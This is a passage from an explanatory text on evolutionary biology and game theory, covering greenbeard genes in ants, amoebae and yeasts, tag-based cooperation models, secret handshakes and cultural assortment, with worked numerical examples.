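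When a quarter of the population carries the gene, a non-carrier's relatedness to a carrier is −1/3. Taking 3 from a non-carrier then counts as a gain of 1, which equals the cost, so this is the threshold in the table. When carriers are very rare, almost everyone is a non-carrier, so a non-carrier's relatedness to a carrier is close to zero, and killing a non-carrier hardly changes the gene's share.

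David Queller argued in 1984 that greenbeards fall outside Hamilton's rule, because average relatedness is zero when partners meet at random. Gardner and West reply that relatedness, r, should refer only to those who receive the help or harm. This makes r equal to 1 for helping greenbeards, and the rule then gives the right conditions.

#### Why they are hard to find

A successful greenbeard gene is hard to detect because it spreads to the whole population. Once every individual has the gene, carriers that help only other carriers appear to help indiscriminately, and carriers that attack non-carriers have none left to attack. Biologists are therefore most likely to notice a greenbeard when something keeps both carriers and non-carriers in the population, or when they can delete the gene in the laboratory.

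Bacteriocins remain visible as greenbeards partly because three types of cell replace one another in a cycle. Cells that produce the toxin kill sensitive cells. Resistant cells that make no toxin then outgrow the producers, because making it slows growth. Once the toxin is gone, sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones, because resistance also slows growth. *Considering internal conflict in the face of natural product biosynthesis* describes the antibiotic genes of *Streptomyces* bacteria as greenbeards too, since genes for making an antibiotic often come with genes for surviving it.

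### Falsebeards

The resistant cells that make no toxin are close to what biologists call falsebeards. A falsebeard shows the cooperators' mark and receives their help but gives none. If everyone has the mark, true greenbeards help everyone they meet, so falsebeards take over, just as defectors do when partners meet at random.

Kin recognition is better protected against defectors. A defector with its family's label may receive help from relatives, but those relatives are also more likely than average to carry the gene for defecting, so defectors receive less help than cooperators do. A green beard offers no such protection if it can become separated from helping, because sharing the beard does not indicate that two individuals share the rest of their genomes.

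Sexual reproduction can separate the beard from the helping when different genes control them. Suppose a carrier of both genes mates with a carrier of neither. If the two genes are unlinked, a quarter of the offspring's eggs or sperm will carry the beard gene without the helping gene. If the genes are so close together that they separate only once in a hundred times, the figure is 0.5 per cent. Tight linkage makes falsebeards rarer at first, but it doesn't reduce their advantage once they exist.

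A greenbeard is better protected against falsebeards when a single gene controls all its functions. If the same protein marks a cell, recognises other cells and binds them together, reproduction cannot separate these functions, and a mutation that removes one will often damage the others. David Haig suggested in 1996 that genes for cell adhesion might work this way. In *The greenbeard effect*, Gardner also expects greenbeards to be more common in asexual organisms, where genes are reshuffled less. Mutation can still produce falsebeards in these organisms.

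Trubenová and Hager (2019), in *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, argue that the association between beard and helping need not be very strong. They treat both traits as matters of degree and calculate how strongly they must be correlated for helping to increase. In groups of 15, with the beard strongly encouraging others to help and equal selection strengths for giving and receiving help, a correlation of 1/14, or about 0.07, is enough. If the beard has a tenth of that influence on others, the correlation must be 0.71, and if it has a hundredth, no correlation is high enough.

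Meeting this condition lets helping increase now but doesn't ensure that the correlation lasts. The simulations had no sexual reshuffling of genes and no new mutations except a single cheat introduced after 500 generations. The cheat's type took over less often when there were more groups, but Trubenová and Hager note that any single newcomer is less likely to take over a larger population. Individuals in their model helped everyone in their group equally, so carriers of the beard received no more help than their companions.

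### Do greenbeards harm the rest of the genome?

Carriers of a greenbeard gene help others who carry it, even if they share few other genes. Some biologists have therefore called greenbeards outlaws, meaning genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. On this view, selection should favour other genes that suppress them.

Gardner and West test this by supposing that everyone has the greenbeard gene, then adding a suppressor elsewhere in the genome. If the suppressor removes both the beard and the helping, its carriers neither give nor receive help. With our payoffs, they earn 0 while the others earn 2, so the suppressor declines. If it removes only the helping, its carriers are falsebeards and earn 3, so it spreads. But a mutation with the same effect in the greenbeard gene itself would also spread. Selection acts in the same direction wherever the change occurs, so there is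 no conflict between genes.

Their argument holds for the cases they model, but not for every population. Biernaskie, West and Gardner (2011), in *Are greenbeards intragenomic outlaws?*, found that greenbeards can be outlaws when partners are relatives. If a carrier's full sibling lacks the greenbeard, helping that sibling would not benefit the greenbeard, so it withholds help. But the carrier's genes that are not linked to the greenbeard each have a relatedness of 1/2 to the sibling. With b = 3 and c = 1, rb is 1.5 for these genes, which exceeds c. If the siblings' extra offspring do not compete with each other, selection therefore favours other genes that restore the help. This conflict is over withheld help, which differs from the original argument's focus on the help a greenbeard gives.

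### Fire ants that kill queens

The best-known harming greenbeard is in the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*. Some colonies have one egg-laying queen and others have many. This difference is associated with two variants, B and b, of the gene *Gp-9*. According to *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene*, ants in single-queen colonies outside the species' native range have only B, while all the egg-laying queens in multiple-queen colonies have at least one b. Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross found in 1998 that workers with b identify queens by smell and kill those with two copies of B.

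The workers' attacks favour b because the surviving queens carry it. But b cannot take over the species, because ants with two copies of it die. Both variants therefore persist, which is why researchers can still observe the killing. When individuals meet at random, a gene for harming those who lack it has to be fairly common before it spreads. Here, the attacks happen within colonies, where b can be common even if it is rare elsewhere.

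*Gp-9* is probably better understood as a marker for a group of genes than as a greenbeard by itself. *GP-9s Are Ubiquitous Proteins Unlikely Involved in Olfactory Mediation of Social Organization* argues that the gene's protein probably does not detect the queens' smell. The gene is part of a supergene, a large set of genes that are inherited together. This tight linkage can keep the scent and the killing associated even though queens carry the scent and workers do the killing.

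A version of the supergene could still cheat by giving queens the right scent but leaving their worker daughters peaceful. This falsebeard would gain if attacking queens harms the workers that do it. *Supergene regulation of ant social organization* notes that a fire ant colony's form seems to depend on the proportion of workers with b as well as on how workers treat queens. The observed killings are strong evidence that workers discriminate by genotype, but they don't show how much attacking harms each worker.

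### Social amoebae

The first greenbeard proposed in *Dictyostelium* was *csA*, a gene for a protein that makes cells stick together. When *Dictyostelium* cells starve, they gather into a body with a stalk of dead cells. Cells with the gene join the streams that form this body, while cells without it tend to be left behind. A single protein therefore brings carriers of the gene together and lets them share the benefits of the stalk.

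But *csA* doesn't vary in nature, so wild cells have no non-carriers to exclude. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) point out in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* that the gene therefore cannot help wild cells tell one strain from another, and that cells without it can cheat when they do get into an aggregate. The gene still shows that adhesion can favour carriers.

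Two neighbouring genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*, are a better candidate because both vary greatly. The *tgrC1* protein is the label on the cell's surface, and the *tgrB1* protein is the receptor that binds matching labels. Receptors from different wild strains can differ in up to 13 per cent of their amino acids.

Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues tested whether the receptor also controls helping. They made cells whose receptor was always active, even without a matching label, and mixed them in equal numbers with ordinary cells. The altered cells went disproportionately to the parts of the body that form the stalk. The ordinary cells made about 24 per cent more spores than they would have among their own kind, and about 33 per cent more in a test with another mutation. However, the altered cells didn't make significantly fewer spores, so the experiment shows a benefit to the partner more clearly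 than a loss to the helper.

They also deleted the receptor from some cells but left the label in place. On their own, these cells made fewer than 200,000 spores, a success rate below 3 per cent. When mixed with ordinary cells, they made 1.4 million and contributed little to the stalk. The ordinary cells' spore production fell by 24 per cent.

Cheating depended on the label. The researchers put the label and receptor genes of a different strain into otherwise identical cells and tested each combination. Cells without a receptor cheated only when their label matched their partner's. Cells with neither the label nor the receptor did not cheat either.

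Cells that keep the label but lack the receptor are essentially falsebeards, so the locus does not rule out cheats. These particular cheats are limited because they make very few spores when they develop alone. They do well only with cooperators, but in nature most amoebae in a fruiting body are close kin. Limited mixing therefore protects this recognition system, which in turn protects cooperators from strains with other labels.

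The amoebae also show that greenbeards and kin recognition can overlap. The two genes have many versions, so wild cells with matching versions are often related across the genome. The label can indicate common ancestry while a linked gene directs help based on that label.

### Two yeasts that form clumps

Budding yeast cells can stick together in clumps called flocs. Cells on the outside shield those inside from alcohol and other chemicals, and some of the outer cells die. Cells that make the adhesive protein also grow more slowly. *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation* (Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues, 2008) traced the clumping to the gene *FLO1*. Cells that used the gene preferentially stuck to one another, however closely or distantly related they were at other genes.

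According to *Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast*, the *FLO1* protein binds most readily to other copies of itself but can also bind less specifically. It attaches to mannose, a sugar on the surface of yeast cells, so a cell that makes the protein can pull in one that doesn't. The cell without the protein gets shelter without contributing to the clump, although two such cells cannot form a clump together.

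Fission yeast is only distantly related to budding yeast and has no *FLO1*, but it has a gene that works similarly. In *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, Wu and Han (2026) studied *gsf2*, whose protein binds to another sugar, galactose. Acid switches the gene on and causes clumping.

Wu and Han mixed equal numbers of cells with an activated *gsf2* and cells without the gene. After 36 hours, carriers made up more than 80 per cent of the clumps and less than 20 per cent of the free cells. If the clumped and free fractions were the same size and cells mixed at random within each, an 80–20 split would give an index of assortment of 0.36, just above what our cooperators need. The researchers separated clumps from free cells and moved them to fresh medium every 12 hours, so the split may reflect several rounds of sorting.

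Sorting was weaker when acid switched on the natural version of the gene than when the researchers controlled the gene artificially. Under the microscope, the clumps formed with acid contained many cells without the gene.

#### Carriers, cheats and acid

In ordinary conditions, carriers with *gsf2* switched on grew more slowly than cells without the gene. In acid, they grew faster and reached a higher density, because clumping protected them. Wu and Han call the behaviour altruistic, but in acid the carriers themselves get at least part of the benefit.

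Cells without the gene still harmed carriers. Wu and Han compared carriers grown alone in acid with carriers grown in an equal mixture with these cells. If the other cells had no effect, the mixture should have held half as many carriers as the pure culture. It held significantly fewer than half at 36, 60 and 72 hours, which suggests that the other cells used shared resources or shelter without contributing.

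To test whether such cheats could spread, the researchers put one cell without *gsf2* among every hundred carriers. In acid, the cheats' share fell. Without acid, it stayed around 1 per cent, even though the carriers' slower growth might have let the cheats increase. This is good evidence that carriers can resist cheats when carriers are common, but it does not show that a few carriers could invade a population without the gene.

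These cheats lacked the whole gene, and with it the protein that serves as the label, so they were not falsebeards either. Wu and Han argue that true falsebeards would be difficult to evolve because *gsf2* provides the label, the recognition and the response. They did not have a mutant that stuck to carriers just as well but avoided the loss of fitness, which would have been a harder test.

The researchers compared two working versions of the gene. The protein contains a repeated segment, with 16 copies in one laboratory strain and 34 in another. When the researchers mixed the strains, the 16-copy cells became more common in the clumps, and cells with the less effective 34-copy version were more often left outside. The 16-copy cells also survived acid better.

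Wild fission yeast varies even more. Of 36 strains from around the world, eight had mutations that probably disable *gsf2*, and the others had between 5 and 35 copies of the segment. Wu and Han suggest that yeast in places without acid can lose the gene with little harm, while selection preserves it where acid is common.

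## Arbitrary tags and secret handshakes

In the yeasts that form clumps, a single gene supplies both the mark and the clumping, so a cell cannot easily have one without the other. A tag, by contrast, is an observable mark with no value of its own, such as a colour, and in most tag models individuals inherit it separately from their strategy. A red cooperator helps only other reds, but these include red defectors, which look the same and help no one.

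A tag is useful only while it is associated with cooperation. Suppose that half the population is red and half is blue, and that partners meet at random. Eight in ten reds cooperate, but only two in ten blues. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoffs per meeting are:

| | Red | Blue | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators earn | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.52 |
| Defectors earn | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

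Defectors do better within each colour, but cooperators do better overall because most of them are red and reds receive more help. This is Simpson's paradox again, with colours in place of groups. If only 70 per cent of reds and 30 per cent of blues cooperate, the association is too weak for cooperators to do better overall, and they average 0.37 while defectors average 0.63.

Even the stronger association eventually disappears, because reds earn more than blues and take over the population. Once everyone is red, the colour no longer distinguishes anyone, and defectors win as they do without tags. Tags can support cooperation in the long run only if something keeps renewing the association.

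### Helping anyone similar enough

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated a population in which this seemed to happen by itself. Each generation went as follows:

1. Each of 100 agents has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. Both are random at the start.
2. Every agent gets three chances to help a randomly chosen agent. It helps if the difference between their tags is no greater than its own tolerance. Helping takes 0.1 from the helper and gives the recipient 1.
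3. The program compares each agent with a random other, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring.
4. One offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly altered tolerance. Tolerance cannot fall below zero.

The same two agents rarely met again, and no agent knew how any other had behaved, so reciprocity played no part. Agents still helped at 73.6 per cent of their opportunities, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations.

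In a typical run, agents at first helped about two thirds of the time, because tolerances were high. Less tolerant agents received nearly as much help and gave less, so they spread. By generation 70, average tolerance had fallen from about 0.5 to 0.02 and the donation rate to 43 per cent. By then a few small groups of agents happened to have similar tags. Their members helped one another and multiplied, until one group made up 75 to 80 per cent of the population.

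Such a cluster does not last. Its members have nearly identical tags, so an agent's exact tolerance hardly affects whom it helps. Tolerance therefore drifts, and it drifts upwards because it cannot go below zero. Traulsen and Schuster (2003), in *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation*, solved a simplified version of the model and traced the swings in tolerance to this upward bias in random changes.

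The drift makes the cluster vulnerable. Suppose its members share the tag 0.50 and have a tolerance of 0.027, the average when a dominant cluster ended. A mutant appears with tag 0.52 and a tolerance of 0.01. The members help the mutant, but it does not help them. If the cluster has 80 members, the mutant receives about 2.4 per generation, while a member is left with about 2.16 after subtracting what it loses by helping. The mutant's offspring inherit its tag and help one another, so they become the next dominant cluster. In the typical run, this happened at generations 226 and 356. The donation rate fell each time and then recovered.

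Riolo and colleagues found that the donation rate depended sharply on some of the settings. With two chances to help per generation instead of three, agents helped only 4.3 per cent of the time. With three chances, the rate stayed near 74 per cent until the cost of helping passed 0.3, then fell to 25 per cent at a cost of 0.5 and 2 per cent at 0.6. When agents instead copied a more successful agent with a probability proportional to its lead, the donation rate was 49 per cent even with a single chance to help per generation.

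### Agents that could not refuse

Two agents with the same tag always help each other in this model, because their tags differ by zero and tolerance is never less than zero. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that this rule built cooperation into the model. Ten generations after a cluster became dominant, an average of 97 per cent of its members had exactly the same tag, and these members could not refuse to help one another.

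In a repeat of the simulation, the only change was that tolerance could fall just below zero, and an agent with a negative tolerance helped nobody. The donation rate dropped from 73.6 to 1.48 per cent. Agents with the same tag were now in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and free riders, which took help but gave none, spread through every cluster.

In their published reply, Riolo and colleagues accepted that identical agents always helped each other in the original, but argued that the new version was too heavily biased towards defection. The new version does produce defectors at a high rate. One offspring in ten gets an altered tolerance, and if the parent's tolerance is zero, half of these alterations are negative, so about 5 per cent of its offspring never help. Riolo and colleagues reported that cooperation emerged when mutation was less biased, and also when a separate inherited trait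 determined whether an agent helped at all. They gave no donation rates for these versions, and said that the amount of cooperation depended partly on how often defectors arose.

The objection is decisive against the original figure of 73.6 per cent, which came from agents that could not defect against their own kind, but less so against tags in general. Both sides agreed that defectors can invade any group that shares a tag. Cooperation then depends on whether another group of cooperators, with a different tag, can grow quickly enough to replace the invaded one.

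### A race between new tags and defectors

With our usual payoffs, one tag replaces another in three steps. In each step, the newcomers make up 1 per cent of the population.

| Common type | Newcomers | Common type earns | Newcomers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red defectors | Blue cooperators | 0 | 0.02 |
| Blue cooperators | Blue defectors | 1.97 | 2.97 |
| Blue defectors | Green cooperators | 0 | 0.02 |

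Blue cooperators can invade a population of red defectors because they help each other and never help reds. Blue defectors then exploit the blue cooperators, and the population returns to defection until cooperators with a third colour appear.

Blue cooperators take about 51 units of time to grow from 1 per cent to half of the population, because at first they seldom meet each other. Once everyone is blue, defectors can grow from one in a thousand to half in about 7 units. Green cooperators cannot start spreading while blue cooperation lasts, because the blues earn nearly 2 and the few greens earn almost nothing. If partners meet at random, a population with a small supply of new tags therefore spends most of its time defecting.

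The new tag also has to be rare among defectors. If some defectors are already green, helping them leaves green cooperators worse off. Green cooperators then do better than defectors of other colours only if more than a third of all greens cooperate. A third of one colour is about 8 per cent of the population when there are four equally common colours, but only a third of 1 per cent when there are a hundred, which a few related cooperators could reach by chance.

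Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, showed that a variety of tags can sustain cooperation in a population where individuals interact with neighbours. They compared populations in which the genes for altruism and beard colour were always inherited together with populations in which the two were only loosely linked. Altruism was unstable and disappeared when the genes were always inherited together, even though tight linkage keeps the colour a reliable sign of altruism. With looser linkage, many colours coexisted and altruism persisted, even when the population had only weak spatial structure.

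Looser linkage between the genes for colour and altruism helps because altruism can move to another colour. When defectors of one colour spread, nearby altruists of other colours do not help them. Reshuffling the genes keeps producing altruists with locally rare colours, so altruists do not all end up with the colour that defectors are exploiting. But if the genes were reshuffled too often, colour would no longer indicate who was likely to help.

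*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a model with the same turnover. Each player has a fixed strategy and one of a limited number of tags. At any time there are a few clusters, most of them cooperative. The average level of cooperation stays high even though the common tags keep changing.

### Cooperation among those who resemble each other

Tags can also support cooperation without spatial structure if they change gradually, so that similar tags indicate recent common descent. *Evolution of cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2009) models each individual's tag as a whole number. An offspring has its parent's number or, less often, the next one up or down. Everyone interacts with everyone else, and cooperators help only those with exactly the same number. Offspring usually inherit their parent's strategy, but with probability u they adopt one at random.

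Over generations, the population drifts along the number line in a loose cluster. A defector that appears among cooperators with the number 12 exploits them, but the cooperators' descendants also spread to 11 and 13, where there may be no defectors yet.

To find out which type does better in the long run, Antal and colleagues compared the cooperators' total payoff with their proportional share of everyone's payoff. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, cooperators are on average more common than defectors if

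bg − cz > (b − c)h.

Here z is the probability that two random individuals have the same tag, and g is the probability that they have the same tag and the same strategy. For three individuals, h is the probability that the first two have the same strategy and the third has the same tag as the second.

In a large population of N individuals, where tags change often and strategies rarely,

g = z(1 − Nu/2) and h = z[1 − Nu(2 + √3)/4].

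Substituting these, z and Nu cancel and leave b√3 > c(2 + √3), or

b/c > 1 + 2/√3, which is about 2.15.

Our ratio of 3 is therefore high enough. For games whose payoffs do not simply add, the condition is (1 + √3)(R − P) > T − S, and both the temptation game and the risk game meet it. Meeting the condition makes cooperators the more common type on average, but defectors can still appear.

The threshold rises if strategies change more often. When an average of one offspring every two generations adopts a random strategy (u = 1/(2N)), b/c has to exceed about 2.57. New defectors then appear in clusters of cooperators before the cooperators' descendants have moved on. Antal and colleagues suggest that tags might change faster than strategies because many genes may affect appearance while only a few affect strategy, and because people may find it easier to change how they look than how they behave.

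#### Imperfect recognition and several traits

Individuals do not usually recognise similarity so exactly. Kroumi (2026), in *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, let the probability of help decline gradually with distance. A cooperator helps with probability

exp(−αd),

where d is the number of steps between the two individuals' tags, added up over all their traits. The parameter α measures how sharply cooperators discriminate. When α is 0.5, a cooperator helps 61 per cent of those one step away and 37 per cent of those two steps away. When α is 3, it helps only 5 per cent of those one step away.

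Kroumi proved that sharper discrimination always lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperators need. Helping more distant individuals increases the number of recipients, but more of them are defectors. In the limit where cooperators help everyone alike, no ratio is high enough.

More traits also lower the threshold. Two lineages that drift apart can easily drift back together when tags vary along a single line, but with many traits each lineage tends to change in a different direction. Individuals that still match are then more likely to share a recent ancestor, and so a strategy. For a very large number of traits, Kroumi's formula gives the following thresholds. The first two columns show the number of changes per generation in the whole population.

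| Tag changes | Random adoptions of a strategy | Help given at a distance of one step | Ratio b/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | none | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 61% | 2.47 |
| 3 | 1 | 90% | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | none | 7.1 |
| 30 | 1 | none | 1.05 |
| 3 | 10 | none | 4.6 |

When tags change often, two traits are enough to bring the benefit-to-cost threshold close to 1, so selection can favour almost any help whose benefit exceeds its cost. With a single trait, the threshold never falls below Antal and colleagues' 2.15. Frequent strategy changes raise it in every case because they keep placing defectors among cooperators.

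These results probably make tags look more dependable than they are. In both models, defectors get new tags only by the same small random steps as everyone else, so they cannot copy the tag of the most generous cluster. Kroumi also assumes that sharp discrimination carries no fitness penalty and is the same for all cooperators, whereas in Riolo and colleagues' model tolerance evolved and destabilised one cluster after another.

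### Four colours on a grid

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod used tags to study in-group favouritism in a model whose final version they published in 2006. *The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior* (Axelrod and Hammond 2003), an earlier draft, describes the model. Each agent inherits one of four colours and two other traits. One trait determines whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and the other whether it helps neighbours of other colours, so there are four possible strategies.

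| Strategy | Own colour | Other colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | helps | refuses |
| Altruist | helps | helps |
| Egoist | refuses | refuses |
| Traitor | refuses | helps |

The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid that starts empty. In each period, an immigrant with random traits arrives at an empty site. Every agent then starts with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three, the same ratio as in our usual payoffs. Offspring go to an empty site next to their parent, if there is one, and each trait has a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

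At the end of ten runs of 2,000 periods, 76 per cent of agents were ethnocentric, and the other three strategies made up the rest. Agents helped in 90 per cent of their meetings with their own colour and refused in 84 per cent of their meetings with other colours. Because 79 per cent of meetings were between agents of the same colour, 74 per cent of all choices were cooperative.

Colour and strategy were not linked, so a blue egoist could take help from blue ethnocentrics and give none. Such egoists spread within blue regions but were then at a disadvantage along the border with another colour. A red ethnocentric and a blue egoist refused to help each other, but only the red one had neighbours that helped it. Red ethnocentrics therefore expanded into regions that blue egoists had taken over.

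At least two thirds of agents were still ethnocentric when Axelrod and Hammond halved or doubled the sacrifice a helper made, the number of colours, the mutation rate or several other settings. The same was true when agents mistook a neighbour's colour 10 per cent of the time.

#### Separating colour from neighbourhood

In one variant of the model, Axelrod and Hammond let offspring settle at any empty site instead of beside their parent. Regions of one colour no longer formed, and egoists did better than ethnocentrics, so tags alone were not enough to sustain cooperation.

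In the second, *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) removed the colours but kept local reproduction, and cooperation rose.

| | Offspring settle next to their parent | Offspring settle anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Four colours | 74% of choices cooperative | Egoists dominate |
| No colours | More cooperation than with colours | Cooperators lose, as under random meeting |

In this model, local reproduction accounts for most of the cooperation, and colour mainly gives agents a basis for refusing to help their neighbours. Axelrod and Hammond report that ethnocentric behaviour can be necessary to sustain cooperation when helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing by a relatively large amount, so the tags may matter more in those conditions. Bausch also found the results sensitive to the model's assumptions about geography.

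Adding tags to a spatial model does not always produce ethnocentrism either. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) gave agents the same four strategies but had them play the snowdrift game on a grid with permanently empty sites. A greater variety of tags favoured unconditional cooperators over ethnocentric ones if the cost of cooperating was low and the empty sites were not too tightly clustered. In the snowdrift game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too, so refusing to cooperate with strangers is less useful.

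### Tags used to withhold help

Unconditional cooperators can spread without tags if interactions are assorted strongly enough. García, van Veelen and Traulsen (2014) found in *Evil green beards* that adding tags to such a population can undermine its cooperation.

Suppose r is 0.4 and everyone is a red unconditional cooperator, earning 2 per meeting. Ordinary defectors cannot invade at this level of assortment, but a blue mutant that helps only blues can. It earns 2 in the 40 per cent of meetings that are with other blues, and 3 in the rest, where a red helps it and it gives nothing back. Its average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, which is more than the reds' 2.

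Once everyone is blue, those who help only blues help everyone, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by drift, as they do among tit-for-tat players. When unconditional cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population, a green mutant that helps only greens can invade in the same way.

García and colleagues call these evil green beard cycles. At low assortment they found ordinary green beard cycles, in which cooperators use tags to find each other among defectors, and defectors later take over. With our payoffs, the change happens at r = 1/3, where unconditional cooperators become able to resist ordinary defectors. Tags help cooperation where it would otherwise fail, but above this level of assortment they let individuals exploit cooperators who would have been safe without tags.

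### The secret handshake

A tag can also be a signal that individuals send before they interact. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considered a population stuck in a stable but poor outcome. A mutant sends a signal that nobody else uses, and sending it does not lower the mutant's payoff. The mutant behaves like the residents towards those who do not send the signal, so it does no worse than they do. With other senders, it plays the strategy that is better for both. This is known as the secret handshake.

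In the donation game, the residents are defectors. The mutants help each other and never help a resident, so they can spread from very small numbers, just as discriminators that make no mistakes can.

Once the handshake is common, imitators known as falsebeards can send the signal and then defect. They spread until the signal is worthless, and cooperation can return only with a new one. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) makes the same point about repeated games, where cooperators have to agree on a new tag once theirs has been copied. Players who meet repeatedly can also test a partner with particular moves instead of looking for a tag. This test is harder to pass without cooperating, but a defector can still imitate the opening moves and then exploit its partner.

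#### Why imitators fail in the stag hunt

The handshake is more durable in games where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. In the stag hunt, one such game, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they earn 4 each, but someone who hunts stag alone earns nothing, and a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other does. Without signals, a population of hare hunters is stable because a rare stag hunter almost always hunts alone.

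Suppose a few mutants send a signal that no one else uses. They hunt stag with anyone who sends it and hare with everyone else. An imitator sends the signal but always hunts hare.

| | Handshaker earns with another handshaker | Imitator earns with a handshaker |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 |

An imitator gains by deceiving its partner in the donation game but loses by doing so in the stag hunt. A population of handshakers playing the stag hunt can therefore keep imitators out.

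Imitators can still stop a handshake from getting started, because a handshaker that trusts an imitator hunts stag alone and earns nothing. Relying on the signal is worthwhile only if more than three quarters of those who send it hunt stag. The signal therefore has to be unused at the start. If hare hunters already send every available signal by chance, the first handshakers will mostly trust the wrong partners. Having more possible signals makes it more likely that one is unused.

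Brian Skyrms studied signals that don't directly affect payoffs in the stag hunt in 2002 and found that they changed which populations ended up hunting stag, even when the signals carried no information by the end. While the population is still mixed, one signal may happen to be more common among stag hunters. Individuals that respond to it gain, and stag hunting spreads. When everyone hunts stag, the signal no longer distinguishes anyone, but nobody needs it, since a hunter who switches to hare earns 3 instead of 4. In the donation game, cooperators always need a way to recognize one another, because a defector they can't identify earns more than they do.

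## Assortment through cultural learning

A secret handshake fails in the donation game once defectors copy the signal, but copying can also help cooperators. People pick up habits from their parents, their neighbours and those they admire, so two people who meet have often learned from the same sources. If one cooperates, the other is more likely than average to cooperate too, even if they are not closely related and have no signal to recognise each other by.

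### Hamilton's rule for learned habits

The fitness of a learned habit is its influence on what other people learn. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* stresses that this need not be related to how many children anyone has. The cost c is the number of learners a person loses by helping, and b is the number a person gains by being helped. The index r is the chance that a helper's partner has learned to help, minus the same chance for a non-helper's partner. Helping spreads if rb > c, as before.

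If people copy only their parents, these numbers are the same as for a gene, but otherwise they can be very different. A helper who gives away food may win so much admiration that more people copy them. This makes c negative, so helping spreads even when people meet at random. A habit can also spread without benefiting the people who have it. Suppose a habit cuts the number of children a person has from four to two but attracts three pupils. If all the children and pupils copy it, five people learn the habit, while someone without it passes on their own way of life to at most four.

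Learning from several people changes r. Suppose each member of a pair copies the same teacher with probability 0.6 and otherwise copies a random stranger. Both copy the teacher with probability 0.36, and in all other cases they are no more alike than strangers, so r is 0.36. That is just above the one third that our cooperators need, even if the two are unrelated. Cultural r can differ from habit to habit, because people may learn honesty from their parents and work habits from their friends, whereas the relatedness of siblings is the same at every gene.

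The rule still holds if learners mix what they see in fixed proportions, as long as we credit each teacher with its share of the influence. It fails when learners transform what they see, for example by always adopting the majority's habit. The habit then becomes more or less common even if everyone has the same payoff. The last term of the Price equation, which is zero when offspring copy their parents exactly, is then nonzero and can outweigh rb − c.

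#### Norms that need enough followers

Many norms work only if enough people follow them. Boyd and Schonmann analyse a joint project that gives b to every member of a group if enough of them contribute, and nothing otherwise. Contributors can invade if c is less than b times the probability that a contributor has enough fellow contributors. The index r gives only the average number of contributors among a rare contributor's companions, so it does not determine this probability.

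Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.4, and the project succeeds if at least half of a contributor's companions also contribute. If two in five contributors live in groups where everybody contributes and the rest are the only contributors in their groups, a contributor's project succeeds with probability 0.4 and contributing spreads. If two fifths of every contributor's companions contribute, the project always fails.

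For large groups with little migration and weak selection, Boyd and Schonmann derive an approximate distribution. It puts the probability that at least a fraction t of the companions contribute at

(1 − t)^((1−r)/r).

With r = 0.2 and t = 1/2, this is 1/16, so the benefit has to be 16 times the cost. Hamilton's rule for simple helping would require only five times the cost.

### How neighbours stay alike

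Copying parents makes siblings alike, and copying neighbours produces clusters like those on Smaldino's grid. People also tend to seek out others like themselves, which brings cooperators together if the likeness includes a tendency to help.

A whole group can become alike at once when its members copy the same prestigious person. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, model how such copying might drive the evolution of cooperation in groups. In the earlier pot game, each contribution of 1 returned 0.4 to each of the five group members. If each of the four followers copies the leader's contribution with probability 0.5, the leader's example adds two contributions on average. The leader therefore gains by contributing, getting back 1.2 on average for the 1 it puts in.

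Conformity, a tendency to adopt the most common local habit, can keep groups different when people move between them. Suppose 90 per cent of people in one village help others and 10 per cent in another do. In each generation, one young person in ten moves to the other village. Everyone then looks at three random residents and adopts the habit that at least two of them share. For comparison, imagine a gene that has no effect on fitness, starts at the same frequencies and moves with its carriers.

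| Generations | Villagers who help | Villagers with the gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% |
| 1 | 91% and 9% | 82% and 18% |
| 10 | 94% and 6% | 54% and 46% |

The villages stay at about 94 and 6 per cent helpers, while the genetic difference keeps shrinking towards zero, because newcomers take up the local habit but keep their genes. Under these rules, conformity can preserve the difference in helping as long as fewer than one person in six moves in each generation.

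Researchers measure such differences with F_ST, the share of a trait's variation that lies between groups. If groups are large and people deal only with their own group, F_ST equals r. After ten generations, it is 0.78 for helping and less than 0.01 for the gene.

Conformity protects defection in the second village just as well as it protects helping in the first. It also keeps a newcomer's habit from spreading while few people share it. If one villager in a hundred helps, a single round of this learning cuts the share of helpers to about three in ten thousand. Chance, a respected leader or some other process has to make helping common in one place before conformity can preserve it.

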